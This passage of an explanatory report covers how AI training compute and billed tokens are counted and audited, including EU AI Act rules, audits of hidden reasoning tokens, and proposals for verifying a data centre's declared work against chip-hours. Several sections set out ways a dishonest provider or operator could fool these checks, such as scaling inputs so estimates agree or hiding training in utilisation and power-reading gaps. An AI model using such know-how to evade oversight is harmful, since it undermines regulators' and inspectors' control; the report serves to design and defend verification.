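Recital 111 of the Act counts toward training compute the computation used for activities meant to improve a model before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. The recital leaves many cases open, and proposals for settling them differ. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly all the compute a project uses, because developers will move work into any category the rules exempt.

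| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Count |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model that the new model learns from | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless others had already released it openly |
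| Fine-tuning only to make the model refuse harmful requests | Count | Count | Leave out, with a justification |

Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. After pre-training, Meta typically had the newest version of Llama generate between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and another model chose the best. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ covers only pre-training, so it doesn't include the computation for this step.

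Work after pre-training can use very little compute or a substantial amount. Erben and colleagues calculate that one fine-tuning method, applied to a 405-billion-parameter model, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget.

Combining models can change the total even more. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP plus any further training, though they admit that developers could use this rule to hide computation. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the existing weights, which would give 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures differ tenfold without any measurement error,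 so a regulator has to know which rule the provider used before comparing totals.

Casper and colleagues argue for counting more compute, in large part because of teacher models. DeepSeek reported that developing its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of R1, from which V3 had learned. Their rule excludes models and datasets that other organisations have already released for free, because the true cost of these is often impossible to find out. It would still count resources that the developer itself released within about the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave out the cost of making it.

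None of these rules clearly covers the steps that a run repeats after a crash. A hardware-based estimate normally includes them because the chips were running, while the other formula leaves them out if *D* counts only the planned tokens. In the Beam run described earlier, the chips ran for about a fifth longer than the surviving steps needed. A difference of that size would use up much of the 30% margin.

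### Estimates that agree and are wrong

Two estimates that leave out the same stage of training can agree closely on a total that is too low. Suppose a provider trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.7 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The architecture-based estimate is 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware-based one is 9.5 × 10²⁴. The estimates are 6% apart, and both are below the threshold.

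However, one trillion of those tokens were synthetic. In a separate job, a model of the same size had generated 10 trillion tokens, and the provider kept the best tenth. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP here. The Commission's rules count this compute, which brings the total to at least 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the provider should have notified. Neither estimate includes the generation job, because the engineers took both the token count and the GPU-hours from the final training run. The regulator could find the missing job by asking for a list of stages with both estimates for each, and checking the list against all the jobs the scheduler ran.

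The two estimates can also agree when their inputs are wrong. An article about Llama 3.1 405B on the technology news site Notebookcheck gave 39.3 million GPU-hours, which is Meta's total for three models, and 16.55 trillion tokens, which is a prediction from Meta's planning for a model of 402 billion parameters. With these inputs, the hardware-based estimate at 38% utilisation is 5.3 × 10²⁵ and the token-based estimate is 4.0 × 10²⁵. Both are too high, but they differ by only a third, so a regulator who compared the totals would have no reason to look for either mistake.

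A dishonest provider can make its estimates agree by reducing the inputs to both by the same factor. If Meta had divided its token count and GPU-hours by five, the estimates would have been 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 8.3 × 10²⁴, both under the threshold and in the same ratio as before. An energy figure calculated from the false GPU-hours would also be consistent with them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect this kind of fraud. They suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but a developer could attribute the performance to better data or more efficient methods.

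### Audits of the underlying records

If a provider's false figures agree with each other, exposing them requires access to records the provider didn't write, or at least to the original logs. Under the EU AI Act, providers calculate and document their own compute. The Commission can request information and evaluate models, but Erben and colleagues note that the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify compute directly.

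Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce an itemised report, justifying every estimate and exemption, that someone else can audit. They also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute. When a developer pays another company for data or model access, it may not know how much compute the work took, but an auditor can check the price against an invoice.

Illinois requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor could test a compute figure only with access to the scheduler logs, cloud bills or meter readings behind it. The developer's summary alone would give the auditor the same two estimates the regulator has.

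## Checking the tokens an AI provider bills

A customer who pays for an AI model has much the same problem as the regulator, because the provider keeps the records behind the bill. Commercial AI services usually charge by the token, at several prices. OpenAI lists separate prices for input (the text the customer sends), cached input (text the provider stored from an earlier request), cache writes (storing that text) and output (the text the model generates). Batch jobs have their own price table.

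Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the provider usually hides that text or shows only a summary. The hidden text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI bills as output, according to its documentation page *Reasoning models*. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary, according to its *Extended thinking* page. Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to Claude models, warns on its own *Extended thinking* page that the billed token count will not match the number of tokens in the response.

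According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer cost about as much as 3,300 output tokens. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a customer asked a reasoning model to say hello world, and OpenAI counted 214 output tokens, 192 of them reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models. At 25 to 1, the customer can see about 4% of the billed output.

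### A customer's log and the invoice

Providers return a usage record with each response, listing the tokens they counted. A customer can save these records, add them up, apply the published prices and compare the result with the invoice. The two often differ for legitimate reasons, even after allowing for time zones and late charges.

One reason is that similar fields mean different things at different companies. The table shows figures that a customer could easily mistake for a complete count.

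| Service | Figure in the usage record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output tokens | Nothing, since reasoning is included |
| xAI's Grok 3 Mini, in 2025 | Completion tokens | Reasoning tokens |
| Google's Gemini, through an interface modelled on OpenAI's | 15 input and 18 output tokens | 142 tokens that appear only in the total of 175 |
| Anthropic | 105 input tokens | 7,123 tokens read from the cache and 7,345 written to it |

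The xAI entry comes from one developer's tests, reported in *Grok 3 API*, and the Gemini figures come from a customer's complaint in *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*. The last row is a sample record from Anthropic's pricing page.

Cached text also makes it hard to turn a token count into a price. According to the engineer Tian Pan, in *Token Accounting Drift*, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads, and 1.25 or 2 times the normal price for cache writes, depending on how long it keeps the text. With the lower write price, the request in the last row costs as much as

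105 + 0.1 × 7,123 + 1.25 × 7,345 ≈ 10,000

ordinary input tokens. A log that used only the 105 would miss about 99% of the input cost, and one that charged all 14,573 tokens at the normal price would be 46% too high. In *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, a customer ran the same six-turn conversation through two OpenAI models. The newer one used 3% fewer input tokens and 29% fewer output tokens, but cost almost twice as much. The customer attributed this to cache writes, which made up about 70% of its input.

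Prices can also depend on the length of each request. In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but $6 if the request had more than 200,000 of them. The higher price applied to every token in the request, and cached tokens counted towards the limit. A request with 200,000 uncached input tokens therefore cost $0.60 for its input, and one with 201,000 cost about $1.21. Two days with the same total number of tokens could have quite different bills.

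Some of the billed input is text that the customer didn't write. An agent's software sends definitions of the available tools with each request, and these count as input. Web search results also count, and Anthropic counts them again in later turns of the conversation. Pan adds that a provider may insert its own instructions, for example on safety or tool use, and may or may not charge for them.

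Customers who count tokens themselves can get the wrong total because the program that splits text into tokens (the tokeniser) differs between models. Pan reports that the tokeniser for Claude Opus 4.7 produces up to 35% more tokens from the same text than the one for Opus 4.6. A customer who kept using the old tokeniser for Opus 4.7 would underestimate the bill, even if the price per token stayed the same.

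Retries and interruptions can also make the customer's log differ from the bill. A request that fails before it reaches the provider costs nothing, but Pan says that providers often bill for one that reaches them and then times out. The customer's software may log both as failures. With streaming, where the answer arrives piece by piece, the usage record comes last. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* tells customers that an interrupted stream may never deliver this record, and that the request may still have used tokens. A program that logs zero tokens in such cases will undercount.

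Pan recommends a daily job that matches the customer's log with the provider's records by request ID. This works only if the provider releases data on individual requests. OpenAI's usage records cover time intervals rather than individual requests, so the customer has to compare totals for each interval and use the saved response records to investigate any gap.

Even a detailed comparison may not settle who is right. In *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results*, a customer reports that several cancelled or failed batches returned no output, while OpenAI's cost export listed $26.41 for input and $185.99 for output. The customer can't tell from their log whether the provider did work on the requests before the cancellation or the charge was a mistake.

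### A bill that matched and still looked wrong

In July 2026, a customer who runs a chess benchmark for AI models found that their saved usage records and OpenAI's bill agreed almost perfectly, but on an implausible figure. The customer describes the problem in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The records showed 13,856,978 output tokens from one GPT-5.6 model. At $15 per million, these cost $207.855, exactly the amount on OpenAI's dashboard.

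The discrepancy was within the records themselves. In the worst case, the model answered with a single move, "d1d4", and the record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens. The customer estimated the real cost across two GPT-5.6 models at about $36, but was billed roughly $320.

The dashboard and the usage records agreed because both apparently took their figures from the same counter. The customers in the thread had to look for other evidence:

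- Some outputs exceeded the limit that the customer had set for the request. One customer's request stopped at its limit of 16,384 tokens, and the record gave exactly that many reasoning tokens, but 273,250 output tokens.
- The customer with the chess benchmark had timed the requests. If the output count was right, the model had generated about 2,000 tokens a second in the worst case. If the reasoning count was right, all 715 requests ran at 60 to 92 tokens a second.
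- Another customer sent a request with a limit of 4,096 tokens to two models. GPT-5.5 reported 4,096 output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol reported 18,586, though both reported 4,096 reasoning tokens.

The timing evidence is the most independent because it came from the customer's own clock. It isn't conclusive alone, since a provider could generate several pieces of text in parallel, but the limits make that unlikely.

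The customers concluded that the counter added the running total of reasoning tokens again each time the model finished a segment of its reasoning. One test had 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven segments and a four-character answer. If the segments were equal in length and the answer was four tokens, this error would give 3,624 + 4 + 3,624 × (7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 18,124 tokens, the same total OpenAI reported.

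An OpenAI employee asked for request IDs and passed the case to a specialist team. By early August, nobody in the thread had confirmed or explained the fault. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, another customer reports a $250 charge for one query and calls the first case unresolved. If the customers' diagnosis is right, this was a counting error rather than an attempt to overcharge, and anyone could have found it by checking whether reasoning and visible tokens added up to the output count. That check would miss an error that inflated the reasoning and output counts equally, so researchers have looked for ways to audit the hidden count.

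### CoIn: committing to the hidden tokens

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit in which the provider has to commit to its hidden tokens before it knows which ones an auditor will check. The auditor is a third party that both sides trust. It never receives the full reasoning, only numerical descriptions of parts of it, called embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The count check has four steps:

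1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks. For each token, it combines an embedding of the token with one of the whole block. The result serves as the token's fingerprint.
2. It hashes each fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This structure is a hash tree and the last hash is its root, which the provider gives to the auditor.
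3. When a customer doubts a bill, the auditor requests the fingerprints of a few randomly chosen tokens, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to get from each one to the root.
4. The auditor recalculates the root. If it differs from the original, the provider has changed or invented a fingerprint.

With 4,096 tokens, the auditor needs only 12 neighbouring hashes to check each token. If a provider claims 5,000 tokens but committed to only 4,000, a randomly chosen position has a 20% chance of having no valid fingerprint, and checking ten independently chosen positions would expose the overcount about 89% of the time.

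The hash tree can't detect meaningless tokens that a provider includes, so CoIn adds two small neural networks. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how well the block fits the visible answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and adds one at a time until the scores are good enough. It flags the provider only if the scores still fail after it has checked every block. The customer can then ask to see the original reasoning.

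Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning researchers can read. They used five datasets of medical, coding, mathematical and general questions, and added fake tokens to some of the samples. When there were three fake tokens for every genuine one, the better version of CoIn had an average detection rate of up to 94.7%. The rate was about 84% for the hardest type of fake text. Smaller overstatements were much harder to catch, with a detection rate of 40.1% for 10% fake tokens.

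The audit is therefore likely to flag a bill that is four times too high, but will more often pass one that is 10% too high. It could also flag honest providers, since the two networks wrongly rejected about 12% and 17% of genuine samples when tested separately. The full audit should make fewer such errors because it keeps checking after a rejection.

CoIn needs the provider's cooperation, and it reveals fewer than 4% of the tokens and less than 40% of the block embeddings. In a test on 100 mathematical samples, Sun and colleagues used this information to reconstruct blocks that were close to the originals in meaning, though not in wording. A company might not want to reveal that much about a model's reasoning.

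### PALACE: predicting the hidden length

An auditor can estimate how much reasoning a question should have needed instead of asking for evidence about each request. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) describes small language models trained to predict the number of hidden tokens from a question and its answer. The system, PALACE, first sorts the question by subject and then uses a model adjusted for that subject.

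During training, the model received a reward of 1 minus its relative error, with a minimum of zero. If the true length was 2,000 tokens and it predicted 1,500, the reward was 0.75. Wang and colleagues tested it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output, so they knew the true lengths. The table shows the results for PALACE built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

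| Questions | Predictions within 33% of the true length | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

PALACE is not accurate enough to challenge an individual bill. If it predicts 3,000 tokens and is within 33% of the truth, the true length could be anywhere from about 2,260 to 4,480. For more than a third of the mathematical questions, the error exceeded 33%, so an auditor who flagged every bill outside that range would flag many honest ones.

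PALACE's predicted totals are more accurate than its predictions for single requests because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. An auditor could use the totals to look for a large, consistent overcharge across thousands of requests. But for medical questions, PALACE's error in the total is more than 10%, so a provider's 10% overstatement might go unnoticed.

PALACE also relies on data from the provider being audited. Training it requires the provider to release example questions with its model's full reasoning and answers, and to prove that the model wrote them. Wang and colleagues present this as an obligation, but no provider is under one now. PALACE would probably also need new examples after each model update, because a new model might produce longer or shorter reasoning on the same questions.

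### A running test for visible text

Token counts can be ambiguous even when the customer sees all the text, because the same text can often be split into pieces from a tokeniser's fixed vocabulary in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the example of "Tangier, Morocco". A model might generate it as four tokens, including "Morocco", while the provider reports "Morocco" as "Mor", "oc" and "co", for a total of six. (They write seven, but the split they show has six.) The customer sees the same text but pays for two extra tokens.

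Their audit requires access to the model, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. For every answer, the auditor first estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write that exact text. To do this, the auditor reruns the model on the same question, blocking any token that would depart from the text. After about seven runs on average, the auditor combines the lengths, weighting them to correct for the blocking. The estimate varies but is right on average.

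The auditor then combines the evidence from successive answers:

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ)

- *i* is the number of the answer, starting at 1.
- *E*ᵢ is the number of tokens the provider reported for that answer minus the number the auditor expected. A positive value suggests overcharging.
- *λ*ᵢ is a weight, zero or larger, that sets how strongly the test reacts to each difference. It can stay the same throughout the audit.
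- *M*ᵢ is the evidence accumulated so far, and *M*₀ = 1.
- *α* is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. The auditor raises the alarm when *M*ᵢ exceeds 1/*α*.

With *α* = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. The table shows three hypothetical answers with *λ* = 0.1.

| Answer | Reported tokens | Expected tokens | *E*ᵢ | Multiplier, 1 + 0.1 × *E*ᵢ | *M*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | +2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
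| 2 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 83 | 80 | +3 | 1.3 | 1.404 |

The provider has reported four more tokens than expected, but *M* is still far below the alarm level of 20, because honest reports can exceed an estimate by chance. If every later answer also had two extra tokens, *M* would grow by 20% each time and pass 20 after another 15 answers.

A larger *λ* would raise the alarm sooner, but it can invalidate the test. The multiplier must never fall below zero for an honest provider, so with *λ* = 0.1 the reported count must never be more than 10 below the estimate. Artola Velasco and colleagues ran 400 trials with honest reports for each model and chose a *λ* 10% below the largest value that kept every multiplier positive. This is sensible, though a later answer could still be more extreme than any in the trials.

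#### What the test guarantees

If the provider is honest and the multiplier condition holds, the expected value of *M* after the next answer equals its current value, and the chance that *M* ever exceeds 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the audit lasts. The auditor can therefore check the result after every answer and stop at any time without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking would increase that risk.

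Artola Velasco and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the test will eventually flag a provider that overstates its counts on average. The proof assumes that the provider's reporting policy doesn't change. The detection time depends on the average overstatement per answer and how much the estimates vary.

The experiments used simulated providers serving three small open models. The researchers ran 150 audits of each honest provider, with up to 100 answers per audit, and none flagged overcharging. When providers split up to three tokens per answer, the audit detected the overcharging after fewer than about 70 answers. The researchers haven't tested a real provider or a proprietary model. They suggest that auditors could also apply the test to token records that customers saved before the audit began, so that a provider couldn't avoid detection by billing honestly only during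 the audit.

The proofs do not establish whether the provider counted any particular request correctly. In the example, *M* remained low after three answers with wrong or doubtful counts, and a high *M* would not have shown which of them was responsible. The absence of an alarm also does not prove that the provider is honest, because the 5% limit applies only to the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider.

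Auditors may also lack the access they need. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, which can give authorities access to a system's source code when other checks have proved insufficient. That provision applies to public authorities examining high-risk AI systems, so it wouldn't obviously let a private auditor inspect a chatbot's billing. Anyone can already use the test on a model whose weights are public.

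### Evidence that the provider doesn't control

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines all three methods and concludes that an aggregate test can miss an overstated total because the audited party supplies the evidence. It discusses remedies that would tie the bill to evidence from other sources.

With **signed metering**, a small program could count the tokens of each answer and sign a receipt that states the count and identifies the request. The program would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including its owner's software. The customer could then match receipts with charges on the invoice one by one. This resembles the hardware receipts for training described earlier, but the program would cover inference and wouldn't need to run the model.

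For visible text, this would settle the ambiguity in "Tangier, Morocco", because the receipt would give the number of tokens the program processed. The receipt would be weaker evidence for hidden reasoning, because it would show how many tokens passed through the counter but not whether the model generated them to answer that customer's question.

**Proofs of computation.** To close that gap, the evidence has to cover the model's work as well as the token count. The provider could run the whole model inside a protected environment that signs a statement of what it did, which Hoque and colleagues call attested inference. Or the provider could supply a cryptographic proof that a specified computation produced the tokens. Either method could keep the reasoning hidden from the customer.

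An independent auditor could rerun a sample of requests and compare its token counts with the bill. It would need the provider's model, the customer's questions, the exact settings and the random choices made during the original run. Without those random choices, the auditor could compare averages over many requests but not verify any individual bill, because a reasoning model can reach the same answer through very different reasoning.

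Hoque and colleagues haven't built any of these systems. The cost of running them at scale is still unknown, and the hardware methods require customers to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI provider. In the meantime, auditors could reduce a provider's influence over the existing tests, for example by training a PALACE-like predictor partly on independently verified data, or by choosing CoIn's scoring networks only after the provider has committed to its tokens. These changes would make overcharging harder, but the auditor would still be estimating the count.

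People can disagree about whether a bill is fair even when the token count is correct. Sun and colleagues call it inflation when a provider secretly instructs its model to reason at unnecessary length, even though the model really generates every token. Hoque and colleagues exclude unnecessarily long but genuine reasoning from their definition and regard it as an efficiency issue. A signed receipt would confirm the number of tokens generated this way, but the customer would still have paid for reasoning that the answer didn't need.

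## Matching a data centre's declared work to its chip-hours

A signed receipt for every token would cover only the requests that went through the provider's billing system. A second model could run on other chips in the same building without appearing on any receipt. Governments that had agreed to limit AI development would want to know about that model, so researchers have proposed a check on the whole site. The operator declares everything its chips did, and inspectors test whether the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing the site could have done. If it does, the operator had little capacity left for secret work.

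Matching declared work to chip-hours is still a proposal, intended for possible international agreements. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes among the steps that had yet to happen. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, mentions some early experiments, but none tests a whole data centre's accounts. They test single components, such as a method for wiping a machine's memory to clear out any hidden work.

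### From snapshots to totals

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of this matching for large training runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, and the operator would keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to the weights in each saved copy. A copy without a transcript would point to an undeclared run.

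In Shavit's scheme, inspectors match individual snapshots. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version based on totals, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart considered this argument hard to make and pointed to forthcoming work by Baker's group, which published the formulas the following year.

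Baker and colleagues borrowed part of their framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. Compute accounting tests completeness. It works only for data centres inspectors know about, so both groups also propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, with inspections to confirm where they are. The examples below assume that the inspectors' chip count is correct.

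### The two records

The inspectors' own record is a count of chip-hours. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, they use 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. To avoid relying on the operator's scheduler, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers. The meters show when the chips were active, and the operator doesn't have to account for chips that were switched off.

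An operator could bypass the meters by powering some of the servers through a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, so inspectors would have to look for both and compare the readings with the heat the building gives off. They would also need tamper-evident casings and cameras to protect the meters. Because the operator would worry about spying, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site under the operator's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do with their instruments.

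The other record is the operator's declaration, which includes models, data, code and results, and must also cover failed work. In the Beam run described earlier, the training steps that counted toward the final model took only 77% of the elapsed time, so an honest operator who declared just those steps would leave 23% of the period unexplained. The operator must also declare non-AI jobs, such as physics simulations, or move them to other kinds of chips.

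Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the records.

| Method | Total for the site | Share that the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Chip-hours from declared work | Active chip-hours, from meters | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) |
| B. Operations from power | Operations, calculated from power draw | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations |
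| C. Physical signatures | Active chip-hours, from meters | Chip-hours whose power or data pattern fits a verified workload |

### Option A: chip-hours from declared work

Option A uses the hardware formula from the EU AI Act section in reverse. Inspectors start with the number of operations the operator declared and calculate how many chip-hours that work should have taken.

Suppose the site with 7.2 million chip-hours has chips with a peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, about the same as an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The operator declares 1.037 × 10²⁵ operations. If the inspectors assume 40% utilisation, the declared work explains

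1.037 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 7.2 million chip-hours

At 40% utilisation, the declared work would take 7.2 million chip-hours, which is the site's whole capacity for the month. But if the operator's engineers had reached 50%, the same work would have taken only 5.76 million, leaving 1.44 million free. That is enough for 2,000 of the 10,000 chips to work in secret all month. At 50% utilisation, those chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in four months.

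The opposite mistake harms an honest operator. Suppose the inspectors assume 50%, but the chips really ran at 40%.

| | Secret work | Honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation that the inspectors assume | 40% | 50% |
| True utilisation | 50% | 40% |
| Chip-hours that the declared work explains | 7.2 million | 5.76 million |
| Chip-hours that the declared work really took | 5.76 million | 7.2 million |
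| Gap that the inspectors see | 0 | 1.44 million (20%) |
| Chip-hours free for secret work | 1.44 million | 0 |

Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors assume a high utilisation, which makes it harder to hide work but can wrongly cast suspicion on honest operators whose utilisation is lower. To limit false alarms, inspectors could use the best utilisation developers have achieved in practice on similar work instead of a theoretical maximum. They could estimate this figure from published and private data and refine it by modelling the particular chips and workload. Utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90% depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, and about 50% is common in training.

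Inspectors could also help an inefficient operator reach the assumed efficiency, and might charge for this, since better efficiency would lower the operator's power bills. Helping a rival country improve its engineering may be politically awkward, but the benefit to that country is limited. An operator that can already reach 40% would get a quarter more computing from the same chips by improving to 50%.

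A chip maker colluding with the operator could also understate its chips' peak speed, which would make the declared work appear to need more chip-hours than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the chips with known models or take some apart and scan their circuits.

An unexplained 20% gap would therefore be a reason to investigate before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then examining the suspicious area more closely, for example by re-running more of its declared work. The IAEA does something similar when a nuclear facility's figures are unclear, sometimes recounting the whole inventory. Inspectors would ask the operator to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation only in an extreme case.

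### Option B: operations from power

An inspector with a detailed power record can try to estimate the number of operations directly, without assuming a utilisation:

total operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*t*) *dt*

*P* is the chips' power draw in watts and *E* is the number of operations they perform per joule. The integral adds up the result over the whole period.

If the 10,000 chips in the example drew 700 watts each for 30 days, they used about 5 gigawatt-hours. At 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, this comes to 1.037 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the declared total. But if the chips performed 10% more operations per joule than the inspectors assumed, the calculation would be about 10²⁴ operations too low.

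*E* is hard to determine because it depends on what the chip is doing. Chips use energy to move data and lose some as leakage, so a job that spends much of its time fetching data from memory performs fewer operations per joule. *E* also depends on the number format, temperature, wear and clock speed. Running a chip faster increases its power draw proportionally more than its output.

One power reading can fit several workloads, so a dishonest operator can choose the most convenient explanation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two servers and two types of work.

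| | If it did work A | If it did work B |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 100 operations | 200 operations |
| Server 2 | 200 operations | 100 operations |

The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, 400 operations in all, but declares the reverse, with 100 operations of A and 100 of B. The declaration fits the meters, so the other 200 operations stay hidden. Inspectors can counter this by rejecting declarations that make no economic sense. This one is suspicious because an operator who wanted both types of work could have done twice as much of each by swapping the work between the servers.

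#### Repeated calculations

The power record also includes work that a normal declaration leaves out. During training, chips often recalculate an intermediate result because fetching the stored one from memory would be slower. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between model operations, which count each calculation once, and hardware operations, which include the repeats.

Suppose the meters show 1.037 × 10²⁵ hardware operations and the operator declares 8.64 × 10²⁴ model operations. If the inspectors allow 1.2 hardware operations per model operation to cover repeated calculations, the declaration accounts for all the hardware operations. But an operator who avoided repeats could do the declared work with 8.64 × 10²⁴ hardware operations and use the other 1.7 × 10²⁴ for something else. If the inspectors allowed no repeats, an honest operator who needed them would have a sixth of its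 hardware operations unexplained.

The agreement could limit the number of repeats, but a complete ban would make training considerably less efficient. The problem doesn't normally arise in inference, which has no backward pass, so this option is easier to use at a site that only serves models.

Options A and B can't both use their strictest assumptions for training. Option A assumes that the operator runs the work as efficiently as possible, which usually involves repeating some calculations, but the strictest form of option B assumes that it repeats none.

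#### Where to put the meters

A few ordinary meters could record a data centre's total power use, but inspectors would have to estimate and subtract the share used by processors, network equipment and cooling. Measuring each chip separately avoids this, although it may mean redesigning servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping error margins small could require a sensor for every AI chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

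If the operator knew when the meter would take its next reading, it could pause the hidden work just before. The meter would therefore have to take readings very often or at random times.

### Option C: physical signatures

Different workloads leave different patterns in a chip's power draw and in the data entering and leaving it. Under Option C, inspectors use these patterns to account for the site's chip-hours. They first verify a declared workload, then work out what its pattern should look like, and then count the chip-hours that fit. If 7 million of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours fit, the remaining 200,000 need an explanation. Because the patterns come from particular chips at particular times, the inspectors would also know which chips and times to check.

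Inspectors could find the pattern a declared workload should produce by running it on a small cluster of similar chips. If the operator's country makes those chips, the hardware could contain a hidden function that produces a misleading pattern. Modelling the workload mathematically avoids this risk but may be less exact. An operator might also find a way to run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, then use the saved time for other work. Baker and colleagues don't know whether this would work and recommend testing it.

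Option C could usefully supplement option A. If an operator found a way to raise its utilisation from 40% to 50%, the new method might also change the power pattern, whereas inspectors who relied on the chip-hour calculation alone would see no gap between the declared work and the chip-hours.

### Why a small error matters at a large site

Even if the inspectors could reduce the total error to 2%, the site with 10,000 chips would have 144,000 unverified chip-hours a month. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly four times the published estimate for training Llama 3.2 1B. At the same percentage error, the number of unverified chip-hours grows in proportion to the number of chips.

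| Chips at the site | Chip-hours in 30 days | 2% of the chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 144,000 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 1.44 million | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 720 million | 14.4 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the largest of these sites, one month's unverified chip-hours would be enough to exceed the EU's threshold, so a fixed percentage is a poor tolerance for this purpose. An agreement would do better to cap the number of unexplained operations per year and calculate each site's tolerance from that cap. The cap would also have to cover all of an operator's sites together, because a hidden run could use a little capacity at each one.

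An error of 2% is also optimistic. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone. They expect methods based on outside sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, while a small amount of undeclared computing is still tolerable. Later, developers will probably need less computing for the same capabilities, so the same undeclared amount will allow more dangerous work.

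### Checking the declared work

Under compute accounting, a dishonest operator gains by declaring too much computing, rather than too little as under the EU AI Act, because invented work can account for chip-hours spent on something else. Inspectors therefore have to test whether the operator really did the declared work.

The basic test is to re-run a random sample. For training, inspectors retrain short segments between checkpoints, as described in the section on training data. For inference, they choose some of the recorded requests, run the same model on them and compare the answers. They can likewise restart a simulation from one of its saved states.

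#### Getting the same answer twice

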